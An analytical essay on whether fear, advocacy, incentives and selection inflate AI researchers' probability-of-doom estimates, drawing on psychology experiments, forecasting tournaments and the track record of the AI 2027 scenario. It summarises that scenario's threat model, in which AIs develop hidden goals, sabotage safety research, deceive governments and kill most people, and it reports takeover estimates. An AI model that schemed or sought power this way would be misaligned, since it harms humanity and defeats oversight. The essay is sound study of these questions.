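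The volunteers who read about poison gave higher estimates. In the first study, the story accounted for about 9% of the variation between the 73 people whose answers the researchers kept. It accounted for 4% in a repeat with 100 people, and 2% in a third study with 227 people and different colours and proportions. The gap, calculated from the test statistics, was about 5 percentage points in the first study and 3 in the other two. The effect is small, but any effect is surprising because the correct answer was on the screen and the child was fictional.

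Harris also tried a story in which nobody could do anything about the outcome. A bomber plane was running out of fuel, and its bomb would land either in a river, where it would do no harm, or on the surrounding land. The land was a crowded city in one version and empty fields in the other. In two studies, with 61 and 110 people, estimates of the chance that the bomb would hit land were no higher for the city than for the fields.

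This suggested that severity matters only when the estimate could affect a decision. To test this, the researchers reused the poisoned orchard scenario. They told some people that the farmer had run out of ways to keep his daughter away from the trees. They told others that he was considering an electric fence, which might itself hurt her, and wanted an estimate to help him decide. The second group gave higher estimates, again by about 3 points on average (192 people). The groups differed when fewer trees were poisoned, but not when nearly all of them were.

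In the last study, 205 people estimated the chance that debris from air force training flights would fall on a town or on wasteland. They gave higher estimates for the town than for the wasteland only when the air force could still choose another site. The overall test of whether control over the site changed the effect of severity was not significant, so this result rests on comparisons the researchers planned in advance.

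Fear does not explain these results well. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in 2001 that people made to feel afraid were more pessimistic about the future than people made to feel angry or happy. But people tend to be more afraid when they are helpless, and in the orchard the higher estimates came from people who could still help. Fear may distort decisions more than it distorts stated probabilities. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that frightened people neglect probability and exaggerate the benefits of precautions. A frightened person could report an accurate probability of 1% and still act much as she would if it were 20%.

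The orchard experiments can't show whether anybody's belief changed. A volunteer who saw that about 10% of the trees were poisoned and told the farmer 15% may have believed 15%, or he may have believed 10% and thought it better for the farmer, as a father, to hear a higher number. Harris and colleagues explain the effect by the unequal harm that different mistakes would do, which fits either reading.

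The conditions that produced the effect are close to those of AI safety work. The outcome is terrible, people think they can still prevent it, and officials ask for estimates to help them decide. A shift of 3 to 5 percentage points would hardly matter to an estimate of 50%, but it could raise an estimate of 5% to as much as 10%, the threshold for the second precaution in the earlier table. The volunteers spent about three minutes on the task, and nobody knows whether the shift would be as large for someone who has studied a question for years.

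### Professional forecasters

Professionals get more practice and feedback than internet volunteers, but their forecasts can still err mostly in one direction. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected 169,163 forecasts for 42 places in the United States over 14 months. Same-day forecasts gave an average chance of rain of 23%, but it rained 18% of the time. The errors were worst at the low end. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, which it did 4,930 times, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. Someone who moves a picnic indoors whenever the chance of rain is above 10% would have moved it every time the forecast was 20%, although the true chance was below their threshold.

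Bickel and Kim suggest that forecasts overstated the chance of rain because of how they were edited, whereas the popular explanation is that forecasters exaggerate on purpose, since people complain more about a wet picnic than about an umbrella they didn't need. Forecasters edited a description rather than the probabilities, for example changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. The program counted any chance up to 29% as dry, so it seems to have treated all of those probabilities as nearly the same.

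The forecasters rarely changed forecasts for more than six days ahead, and those were worse overall. Their average was too low at seven days and too high at eight. So human judgment made the forecasts much more useful but added a bias at the low end. Something like the editing program could also affect surveys about AI, if respondents use 5% and 10% interchangeably to mean "unlikely, but take it seriously". The average answer would then be too high even if nobody was afraid or had anything to gain.

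Economists have a better way to test whether a biased forecast comes from a biased belief. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2008), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied predictions of US output growth from a quarterly survey of professionals. Of the 108 forecasters who took part at least 20 times, 90 predicted too little growth on average. Under the usual test of rationality, which assumes that forecasters mind errors in both directions equally, the bias was statistically significant for 29 forecasters.

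But a rational forecaster who minds one kind of error more should shade her forecasts. In the model used by Elliott and colleagues, the penalty for an error e, the actual growth minus the forecast, is

- αe² if growth turns out higher than the forecast
- (1 − α)e² if growth turns out lower than the forecast.

When α is 0.5, predicting too much growth is as bad as predicting too little, and the best forecast is the mean. When α is 0.4, predicting too much is one and a half times as bad. Suppose a forecaster thinks growth will be either 2% or 4%, with equal probability, so her mean is 3%. With α at 0.4, she minimises her expected penalty at the forecast f where 0.4(4 − f) = 0.6(f − 2), which gives 2.8%. Her forecasts will continue to be too low on average, even though there is nothing wrong with her beliefs.

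When the economists allowed for unequal penalties, they rejected rationality for only about 5% of the forecasters under most versions of the test, which is what chance alone would produce. The values of α needed were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, so the penalties didn't have to be very unequal.

The test partly guards against a theory of penalties so forgiving that it could excuse any forecast. It requires a single value of α to account for all of a forecaster's errors, including how they relate to information she already had, such as her previous errors. If she ignored that information, different parts of her record would call for different values of α, and the test would reject the hypothesis that she was rational. But the economists admit that with so few forecasts per person, the test has little power to catch irrational forecasters. They have shown that the bias doesn't prove irrationality,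 but not that the forecasters were rational.

A series of alarming forecasts about AI would be just as ambiguous, unless the forecasters also said how harmful they thought it would be to overestimate the risk and to underestimate it.

### After placing a bet or arguing a case

Researchers also commit themselves to views by taking jobs, signing open letters and arguing in public. *Postdecision Dissonance at Post Time* (Knox and Inkster, 1968) tested the effect of commitment at a Canadian racetrack. Some people rated their horse's chances just before betting on it, and others just after. Those who had already bet were more confident, though nothing about the horses had changed. Knox and Inkster attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. On their account, people who have just bet on a horse feel more comfortable if they believe it will win.

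This is close to the before-and-after comparison that was missing for cryonics, though someone still on the way to the window may not have made up her mind. Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977), in *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*, found the same thing when they compared visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition who were about to play games of pure chance with visitors who had just paid to play. Their result is harder to explain by supposing that the later group had thought more about their choice, because thinking doesn't help in a game of chance.

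If commitment works through discomfort, a larger bet should produce more confidence. Stevick, Martin and Showalter (1991), in *Importance of Decision and Postdecision Dissonance*, tested this with 129 bettors at a track in West Virginia. Confidence rose after the bet, but people who bet more than $5 were not significantly more confident than people who bet less. This counts against the simple idea that belief grows in proportion to the sacrifice, though it would be rash to predict from it what happens when someone stakes a career on a belief.

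Debating competitions are a closer comparison with advocacy. The organisers assign each team at random to argue for or against a motion, so the two sides have the same opinions on average before they learn their side. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments, on 19 motions. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and were not allowed to look anything up. They answered questions just before the debate and again after it.

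The researchers measured three things. First, they asked debaters how likely it was that a factual statement was true, choosing statements that would help one side. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, the statement was that over 35% of British respondents to a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area. Second, they asked how likely it was that teams arguing for the motion would win most of the *other* debates on it, so that a debater's opinion of her own skill would not affect her answer. Third, they had debaters divide money between a neutral charity and one that favoured one side.

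Debaters tended to believe facts that favoured their side and to think it had the stronger case. On these two measures, the gap between the sides was about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average debater on one side was more favourable to it than about 60% of the debaters on the other. The charity measure showed only weak signs of a difference. The effects were about a fifth as large as the average effect in laboratory studies, perhaps because those studies chose more divisive topics or because journals prefer to publish large effects.

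An hour of hearing the other side's arguments barely changed the gap. The debaters had listened, since they could list more of their opponents' arguments than before. Differences that came from their own politics did shrink during the debate, so argument could reduce disagreement where nobody had assigned them a side.

Schwardmann and colleagues also paid for accuracy, which makes it harder to dismiss the answers as team spirit. If a debater said a statement had a probability of r%, her chance of winning a prize was

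1 − (R − r/100)²,

where R is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Suppose she believes that the probability is 60%. If she says so, her chance of winning is 76%. If she says 80%, it falls to 72%. At the two online tournaments the researchers offered some teams a prize of €5 and others €50, and the larger prize did not significantly reduce the effect. In this example, though, the exaggeration costs her an average of €2 with the larger prize and 20 cents with the smaller one, and only if the organisers draw that answer for payment. The experiment shows that the bias survives a modest price, but a person who enjoys being on the right side might well pay €2 for it.

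Debaters with more practice and success were less biased about the facts, but just as biased about which side had the better case. The judges at the tournaments predicted that the debaters would persuade themselves, so knowing about the effect did not make it go away. Part of the cause seems to be that people look for arguments on their own side and then forget that they looked harder there. Someone who has spent a decade collecting ways that AI could go wrong, or ways that it could help, could easily make the same mistake.

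The effect could be stronger in AI researchers than in debaters, because debaters get a new side each round, while a researcher may argue one side for years. It could also be weaker, since many researchers at least want to be right, whereas debaters want to win a contest. It also isn't clear how to convert a quarter of a standard deviation on a question about a poll into percentage points of p(doom).

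### Reasons to underestimate a danger

In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested another source of bias, that people deny a problem because they dislike the remedy. Republicans in the United States were more willing to accept a scientific statement about climate change when the proposed remedy relied on free markets than when it relied on government regulation. Supporters of gun control took violent break-ins less seriously when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. In AI, an engineer who dreads a licensing system has a reason to doubt the danger that would justify one, and people who want technology companies to have less power have a reason to believe in that danger.

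The evidence for wishful thinking, which many people assume protects us from believing in disasters, is weaker than its reputation suggests. The psychologists Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu looked for what they called "the elusive wishful thinking effect" in about 1,300 probability judgments. People rated good outcomes as more likely than neutral ones in only 30% of them.

A related finding is that most people think they are less at risk than the average person. This can happen without any optimism. Suppose one person in ten has a 50% risk of an illness and the other nine have a 2% risk. The average risk is 6.8%, so nine people out of ten are right to say that theirs is lower. The five studies in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) accounted for such effects. They found no remaining optimism, and in some of them people overestimated the chance of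 severe outcomes.

Joachim Vosgerau's *How Prevalent Is Wishful Thinking?* (2010) offers an explanation for these mixed results. He argues that having a stake in an outcome, good or bad, makes people tense or excited, and that they mistake this feeling for a sign that the outcome is likely. Weber expected something similar for a different reason, since underestimating a good outcome can also hurt people if it stops them from trying for it. If either is right, people who care a great deal about AI may overestimate the chance of both catastrophe and utopia, and underestimate the chance of less dramatic futures in between. Comparing only their p(doom) with other people's would miss the overestimate of utopia.

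### Selection and influence

Suppose that AI safety researchers put the probability of a disaster at 15% on average, and people who build AI products put it at 5%. People choose these jobs partly because of what they already think, and that could explain the whole difference, so a critic can't conclude from the gap alone that working on safety makes people worried.

Self-selection into safety work could raise the field's average probability estimate even if nobody is biased. Suppose the evidence supports 10%, but random errors lead a third of the people who study it honestly to estimate 5%, a third 10% and a third 15%. If those at 15% go into safety and those at 5% join product teams, the average will be too high among safety researchers and too low on product teams. A critic would be right that the safety researchers' average is too high, but fear and advocacy wouldn't be the cause.

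Or the people at 15% might have read more, and what they read might support 15%. Then the same selection would fill the field with people with accurate credences, and the rest of the profession would underestimate the risk. An outsider can't tell from the gap alone which group is closer to the evidence.

*Influence* means that the field itself changes what its members believe. The study by Ahmed and colleagues gives some reasons to expect this. The activities it describes as holding the community together include forums and career advice, which can make students worried about AI as well as recruit those who already are. A newcomer may then find colleagues, reading and grants to apply for all within the same circle. But the study describes how the community works and doesn't follow individual members' credences over time. The 2025 survey that found two camps among AI experts doesn't either,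 so it can't show whether people joined a camp because of their views or adopted their views from it.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to survey people before they enter the field and again later. Fellowships and training programmes would be a good place to start. Many have more good applicants than places, so the applicants who narrowly missed out should resemble those who narrowly got in.

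| What to measure | If worried people join | If the field makes people worried |
|---|---|---|
| Credences of applicants, compared with similar people who don't apply | Higher before they start | About the same before they start |
| Later change, compared with applicants who just missed a place | About the same in both groups | A larger rise among those who got in |
| Credences of people who leave | Lower than their colleagues' before they left | Similar before they left, and perhaps falling afterwards |

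The last row matters because people who stop worrying may leave for other jobs. If they do, the average probability estimate among those who stay will rise from year to year even if none of them has changed their mind. Researchers who surveyed only current members would mistake this rise for the group's influence on its members' judgments.

Even a clear rise in probability estimates among the people admitted to the programme would not prove distortion, because they may have learned about real failures of AI systems and updated sensibly. To separate learning from advocacy, researchers could borrow the design of the debating study. They could give every participant the same reading, then randomly assign half to write the best case that a model is dangerous and half to write the best case that it is safe. Everyone would then give probabilities on questions that can be checked within a year,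 and would be paid for accuracy. If the two groups' answers differed, the cause would be the side they argued, because both groups had the same evidence.

Until someone collects such data, I would guess that selection accounts for most of the gap between safety researchers and their colleagues, because worry is an obvious reason to take the job. The job itself seems likely to have some influence too, since the debaters were swayed in only 15 minutes by a side they hadn't chosen.

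### What people gain by saying a number

A person who works on AI safety has several reasons to give a high p(doom). The field's largest donors fund it because they think the risk is serious, so an applicant who calls the risk negligible weakens her own case for a grant. A high estimate also implies that her work is more important, and it attracts more attention from journalists. She may also think that people will later judge her less harshly for a false alarm than for failing to warn of a real danger, an unequal penalty similar to the one economic forecasters face.

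A researcher also has reasons to give a low probability. If she says 50%, an official may stop listening to her and an academic department may not hire her. If she wants to seem reasonable, she might therefore say 10% in public and something higher to her friends.

At AI companies, the more obvious pressures push probability estimates down. Staff often own shares whose value depends on selling AI. Their colleagues are trying to release the product, and a warning may bring a delay or a new law. A former OpenAI researcher described the effect on internal discussion there, saying that optimistic claims faced a much lower bar. An employee who is uncomfortable believing that her work might kill people can reduce the discomfort by resigning, by deciding that the danger is small, or by deciding that the danger is large and her company should be the one to handle it. The last option lets her stay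 in the job without lowering her estimate of the danger.

Company leaders sometimes have a reason to exaggerate as well. Saying that a model could be dangerous implies that it is powerful, which appeals to investors. A company's warnings therefore don't always go against its interests.

There is a little evidence from economics that employers affect forecasts. In a second survey, which recorded where forecasters worked, Elliott and colleagues compared six academics, 12 people from industry and 15 from banks. The academics' forecasts came closest to treating errors in both directions equally. The researchers tested whether each forecaster was both rational and equally averse to errors in either direction, and rejected this for none of the academics, one of the industry forecasters and six of the bankers. The groups are tiny, and the differences may reflect who chooses to work for a bank, just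 as the judgments of people in AI safety may reflect who chooses that work.

An incentive to state a particular probability could become an incentive to believe it. In the debating study, judges gave higher scores to speakers whose beliefs matched the side they drew, which suggests that sincerity is an advantage. In most kinds of forecasting, the prospect of a bad score discourages people from talking themselves into a belief. A weather forecaster who persuades herself that it will rain finds out the next day whether she was right, but someone who gives a p(doom) for the next fifty years may never be scored.

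## Have forecasts from people worried about AI been too high?

People who worry about AI have forecast benchmark scores, company revenues and the dates of technical milestones. Many of these forecasts can now be checked, though nobody can score a p(doom) yet. If worry generally inflates credences, the forecasts should mostly have been too high, with AI advancing more slowly than predicted.

### Estimates from 2026

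Some of the most alarming recent estimates come from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano warned, in a Toronto lecture that November, of a high risk of an "AI takeover" within three years. He means that AI systems would run things as humans do now, and that people would have as much chance of stopping them as a private citizen has of stopping the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, but he would call it a takeover even if they didn't. A week later he gave shorter-term figures in the podcast *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

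Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026). The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI several times a year. One of its questions concerns ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with a baseline that superforecasters set in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives the panel's answers from February.

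| Who | Event | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover, if development continues as fast as possible | Within 3 years | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Within 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence, if developers don't slow down | Within 1 year | About 1 in 3 |
| Hassabis | AI with human-level ability across a broad range of tasks | In 2 to 3 years | Expects it |
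| Panel of superforecasters | AI beats the 2024 baseline on ForecastBench | By 2028 | Median forecast |
| Panel of experts | The same | By 2030 | Median forecast |

These are different events, and two of the estimates depend on a condition. If governments force AI companies to slow down, nobody will be able to tell whether the coin-flip estimate was right. Christiano also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, which Gibbs (2026) made into the headline *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. Wells's subtitle turned the remark into a claim that AI "will probably kill most of us", but the most likely of many causes of death can still have a probability well below 50%.

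Superforecasters gave the earliest date on the panel, which is surprising because they are usually the sceptics. But many of them doubted that the milestone would mean much. According to Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, they complained that many of the questions are about weather, sport and financial data, where AI has an advantage. They also complained that so many systems are taking the test that one will eventually pass by luck.

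### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four were about AI's results on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

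| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress. The superforecasters were further off, though by some measures only modestly. Under the squared-error rule from the debating study, where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst, the superforecasters scored 0.95 on the olympiad question and the experts scored 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

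The four misses in the same direction are closer to one large error than to four separate ones, because they had much the same cause. Language models improved faster than almost everyone expected, and a forecaster who didn't foresee that was likely to get all four questions wrong.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress rapidly. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did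 no better than a simple forecast of no change.

These results don't compare worried people with unworried ones, because the institute grouped people by expertise, and both AI experts and superforecasters can be worried or unworried about AI. The institute also sorted people into quarters by accuracy and looked at what each quarter believed about the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these beliefs were all close to zero, so people with high estimates of existential risk were not noticeably better or worse at short-run forecasting. This is only weak evidence about whether worried people's forecasts are too high, since the accuracy scores cover every topic in the tournament and don't show whether a person's errors were too high or too low.

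A smaller study by the Forecasting Research Institute, with 22 participants, did separate the two camps. The "concerned" group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would most change their minds, so a fair comparison of their records will take a few more years.

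### Forecasters who were mostly worried

A survey that asked people to predict AI's progress during 2025 provides a better test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the answers of 421 people, recruited mainly through posts on X and a monthly newsletter about AI. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans would lead to something as bad as extinction, and half expected such AI by 2030.

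| Result by the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
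| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These worried forecasters overestimated progress on one benchmark, underestimated it on two and were almost exactly right on the other two. They also expected only about half the revenue the companies reached. Their clearest overestimate was how many other people would share their concern.

Respondents also underestimated one of the dangers. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and it did. In a separate study, biology experts and superforecasters also underestimated how much AI would help people with biology. A company's rating of its own product is an imperfect measure of danger, but someone whose fear was inflating their forecasts would be unlikely to underestimate the chance of this change.

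About a third of respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average over the seven questions in the table, 77% of the ranges contained it, which is good calibration. The lowest figure was 58%, for revenue. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than people who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Because so few respondents were relaxed about AI, we can't tell from the survey whether relaxed people would have done better.

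### What *AI 2027* predicted

Critics cite *AI 2027* more often than any other forecast as an example of exaggeration. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, led the writing. Eli Lifland, another main author, explained the plot and how they wrote it in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026).

In the story, AI models get steadily better at programming through 2026 and speed up AI research. By early 2027 a fictional American company called OpenBrain has almost automated coding, and China steals its model. OpenBrain's AIs then improve themselves so quickly that within about a year they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. They also develop goals of their own. Staff notice signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, somebody leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and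 a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

If the committee votes to keep racing, the AIs build successors that share their goals. Governments and companies give the AIs more and more control, and robots build more robots. The United States and China sign a deal to end their arms race, unaware that the AIs on both sides are working against them. In 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI and has just enough time to make it work. The authors thought the first ending was more likely. Lifland says they wrote the second partly because a single ending might have made them seem more certain than they were.

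A story this detailed is bound to be wrong somewhere. Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the AIs develop. Choosing the most likely event for every month would not have made the story realistic either. He imagines a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always picks the most likely event will leave it out, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%.

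### How the scenario has done

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. At that speed, an event the scenario places a year after its publication would take about 18 months. Progress on SWE-Bench Verified was especially slow. The best score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

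The 65% depends on some debatable choices. The forecasters averaged their predictions by category so that the many predictions about computing power would not dominate the result. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters also had to decide what they had predicted about METR's "time horizon", which is the length of coding task that AI can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a person. AI progressed at 104% of the pace predicted in a typical run of their model, but at 66% of the pace in the graph they first shared, which contained an error.

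Outsiders have rated the AI 2027 scenario's predictions fairly well. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) listed 53 predictions and in April judged 27 confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Another 4 were behind, and the other 22 were just emerging or not yet testable. AI's hacking ability arrived about a year earlier than predicted, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that scores on a test of computer use were about a month behind the scenario's schedule.

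The AI Futures Project regraded the scenario in the summer of 2026 and estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. If AI continued at 75% of that pace, then in mid-2027 a leading company would reach the point where it would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The group admitted some clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and a survey measure of public concern about AI had barely moved.

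So the scenario was too fast, as its critics expected, but it was much closer than the superforecasters were on the olympiad. These grades mostly cover the early, less dramatic part of the story, so they provide little evidence about whether AIs will form goals of their own or seize power.

Kokotajlo had made a similar attempt in 2021 with an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like". Collier (2026) calls it "frighteningly accurate" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of the essay's mistakes. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. People noticed this essay partly because it turned out well, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast they had picked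 out in advance.

### Why 2027 was not the authors' best guess

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the group began drafting the scenario in early 2024. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The group kept 2027 because moving the whole plot would have been a lot of work and everyone on the team still considered it one of the most likely years. The Astral Codex Ten post that launched the scenario was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

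The table shows how their median forecasts have moved. The last row comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the other rows come from its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The older entries use slightly different definitions of AGI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
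| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

A median still leaves out most of what Kokotajlo believes. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes the distribution Kokotajlo had published, before his April update, for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The most likely year comes before the median because such AI could arrive decades later than expected but not much sooner.

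Many journalists treated the title of *AI 2027* as a prediction. *Inc* reported that an expert who had "predicted AI would end humanity in 2027" was changing his timeline, although most people in the scenario survive until 2030 even in the bad ending. The AI Futures Project complains that the *Guardian* and others compared the authors' old most likely year with a newer median. In Kokotajlo's distribution those are two years apart, so this comparison would show a two-year delay even if Kokotajlo had not changed his mind. Some articles also attributed Lifland's later dates to him. The reporters were right about the direction, since Kokotajlo's median moved more than two years later before it moved earlier again.

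Ord fears that people will call the whole field discredited if 2027 passes quietly. According to the distribution he describes, a quiet 2027 was much more likely than not. But AI 2027 puts the year in its title, and its authors could have expected many readers to take that as a forecast.

Other early dates are harder to excuse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that the company's version of this forecast will be clearly wrong by mid-2027, but says it is unclear whether Anthropic meant a probability above 50%. Other people have underestimated AI. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions about what AI would still be unable to do at the end of the year. Its author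 had been 80% sure that AI would not play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game as well as a typical ten-year-old, and by June two models had finished Pokémon games. A calibrated forecaster gets one in five predictions made with 80% confidence wrong, so neither example proves much alone.

### Why catastrophe forecasts are harder to score

Someone can forecast AI progress accurately and still be wrong about its effects. A p(doom) is roughly the chance that powerful AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it then causes a disaster. The sceptics in the small study gave a catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 0.12%. If they had given powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by then, becoming certain of its arrival would raise their estimate only to 0.24%. The concerned group's 20% would still be more than eighty times higher. Nearly all of that disagreement is about how likely powerful AI is to cause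 a disaster, and olympiad medals are weak evidence on that question.

It can take many years without a disaster to show that a forecast of AI risk was too high. Suppose one person puts the risk of a takeover at 10% a year and another at 1%, and an observer thinks they are equally likely to be right. After one year without a takeover, the observer should give the first person a 0.90/(0.90 + 0.99) = 48% chance of being right. It would take about 24 such years for the odds to reach ten to one against the first person. If a takeover happened in the first year and the observer survived, the odds would immediately move to ten to one in the first person's favour.

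Precautions also make warnings harder to judge. If companies slow down because of Christiano's lecture and no takeover follows, he could say the warning worked, and a critic could say there was never any danger. The AI Futures Project now assumes in its timeline forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This separates its view of the technology from its guesses about politics, but if governments intervene, nobody will be able to score the forecasts properly.

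### A test that needs no outcome

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests a way to find some faulty credences before the outcome is known. A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expects future evidence to raise her credence on average, she should raise it now.

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI disaster by 2100 at 10%, and let q be the chance she gives to ever reaching 20%. If she never reaches 20%, her later credence could be as low as zero but no lower. So her credence today must be at least q × 20%, which gives

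q ≤ 10%/20% = 50%.

She should think there is at most a 50% chance that her credence will ever double from 10% to 20%, and in general at most a 1/x chance that it will ever rise x-fold. This holds even if her credence later falls, because the calculation applies to the moment she first reaches 20%.

Carlsmith uses the test to argue that one of his own estimates was too low. A report he wrote put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, those estimates imply that the chance of catastrophe would be only about 8% (5/65) once it existed. When he imagined facing machines that could outdo humans at science and strategy, he expected to be much more frightened than that. If he had expected to put the chance at 30% at that point, for example, his original estimate should have been at least 19.5% (0.65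 × 30%).

The same reasoning can show that a credence is too high. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of disaster at 50%, but also thinks there is an 80% chance that her estimate will have fallen to 10% or less in ten years. Even if she would become certain of disaster in the other 20% of cases, her credence today should be at most 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100%, or 28%. The test is especially strict for people who are almost sure of doom. Carlsmith points out that someone at 99.99% should give less than a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%.

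A person may still expect to become more worried, within limits. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, people in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them. Their risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. They should therefore think it 80% likely that they will see no sign there and raise their estimate to 10%. Someone who thinks AI will probably arrive and probably be safe is in a similar position. But if the people in the boat raise their estimate to 50% when they see no sign, either they have learned something else or their 8% was wrong.

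Old forecasts can be checked against later ones. In 2021 Lifland gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By January 2026 his median for AGI was the start of 2035, so his credence had risen about fivefold, allowing for the difference in definitions. In 2021 he should have given a rise that large only about a one-in-five chance. He says he had assumed that people in AI safety were biased towards short timelines, so he may have set his own credence too low in correcting for that bias. One surprise of this size is not unusual. But according to Ord, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus also went from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. Either forecasters had been leaning towards late dates for some time, or one large surprise affected nearly all of them.

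Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano recently changed his mind partly because of hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month. If he had thought such results unlikely so soon, they are a good reason for him to become more worried. If he had expected them, his earlier estimate should already have included most of the worry.

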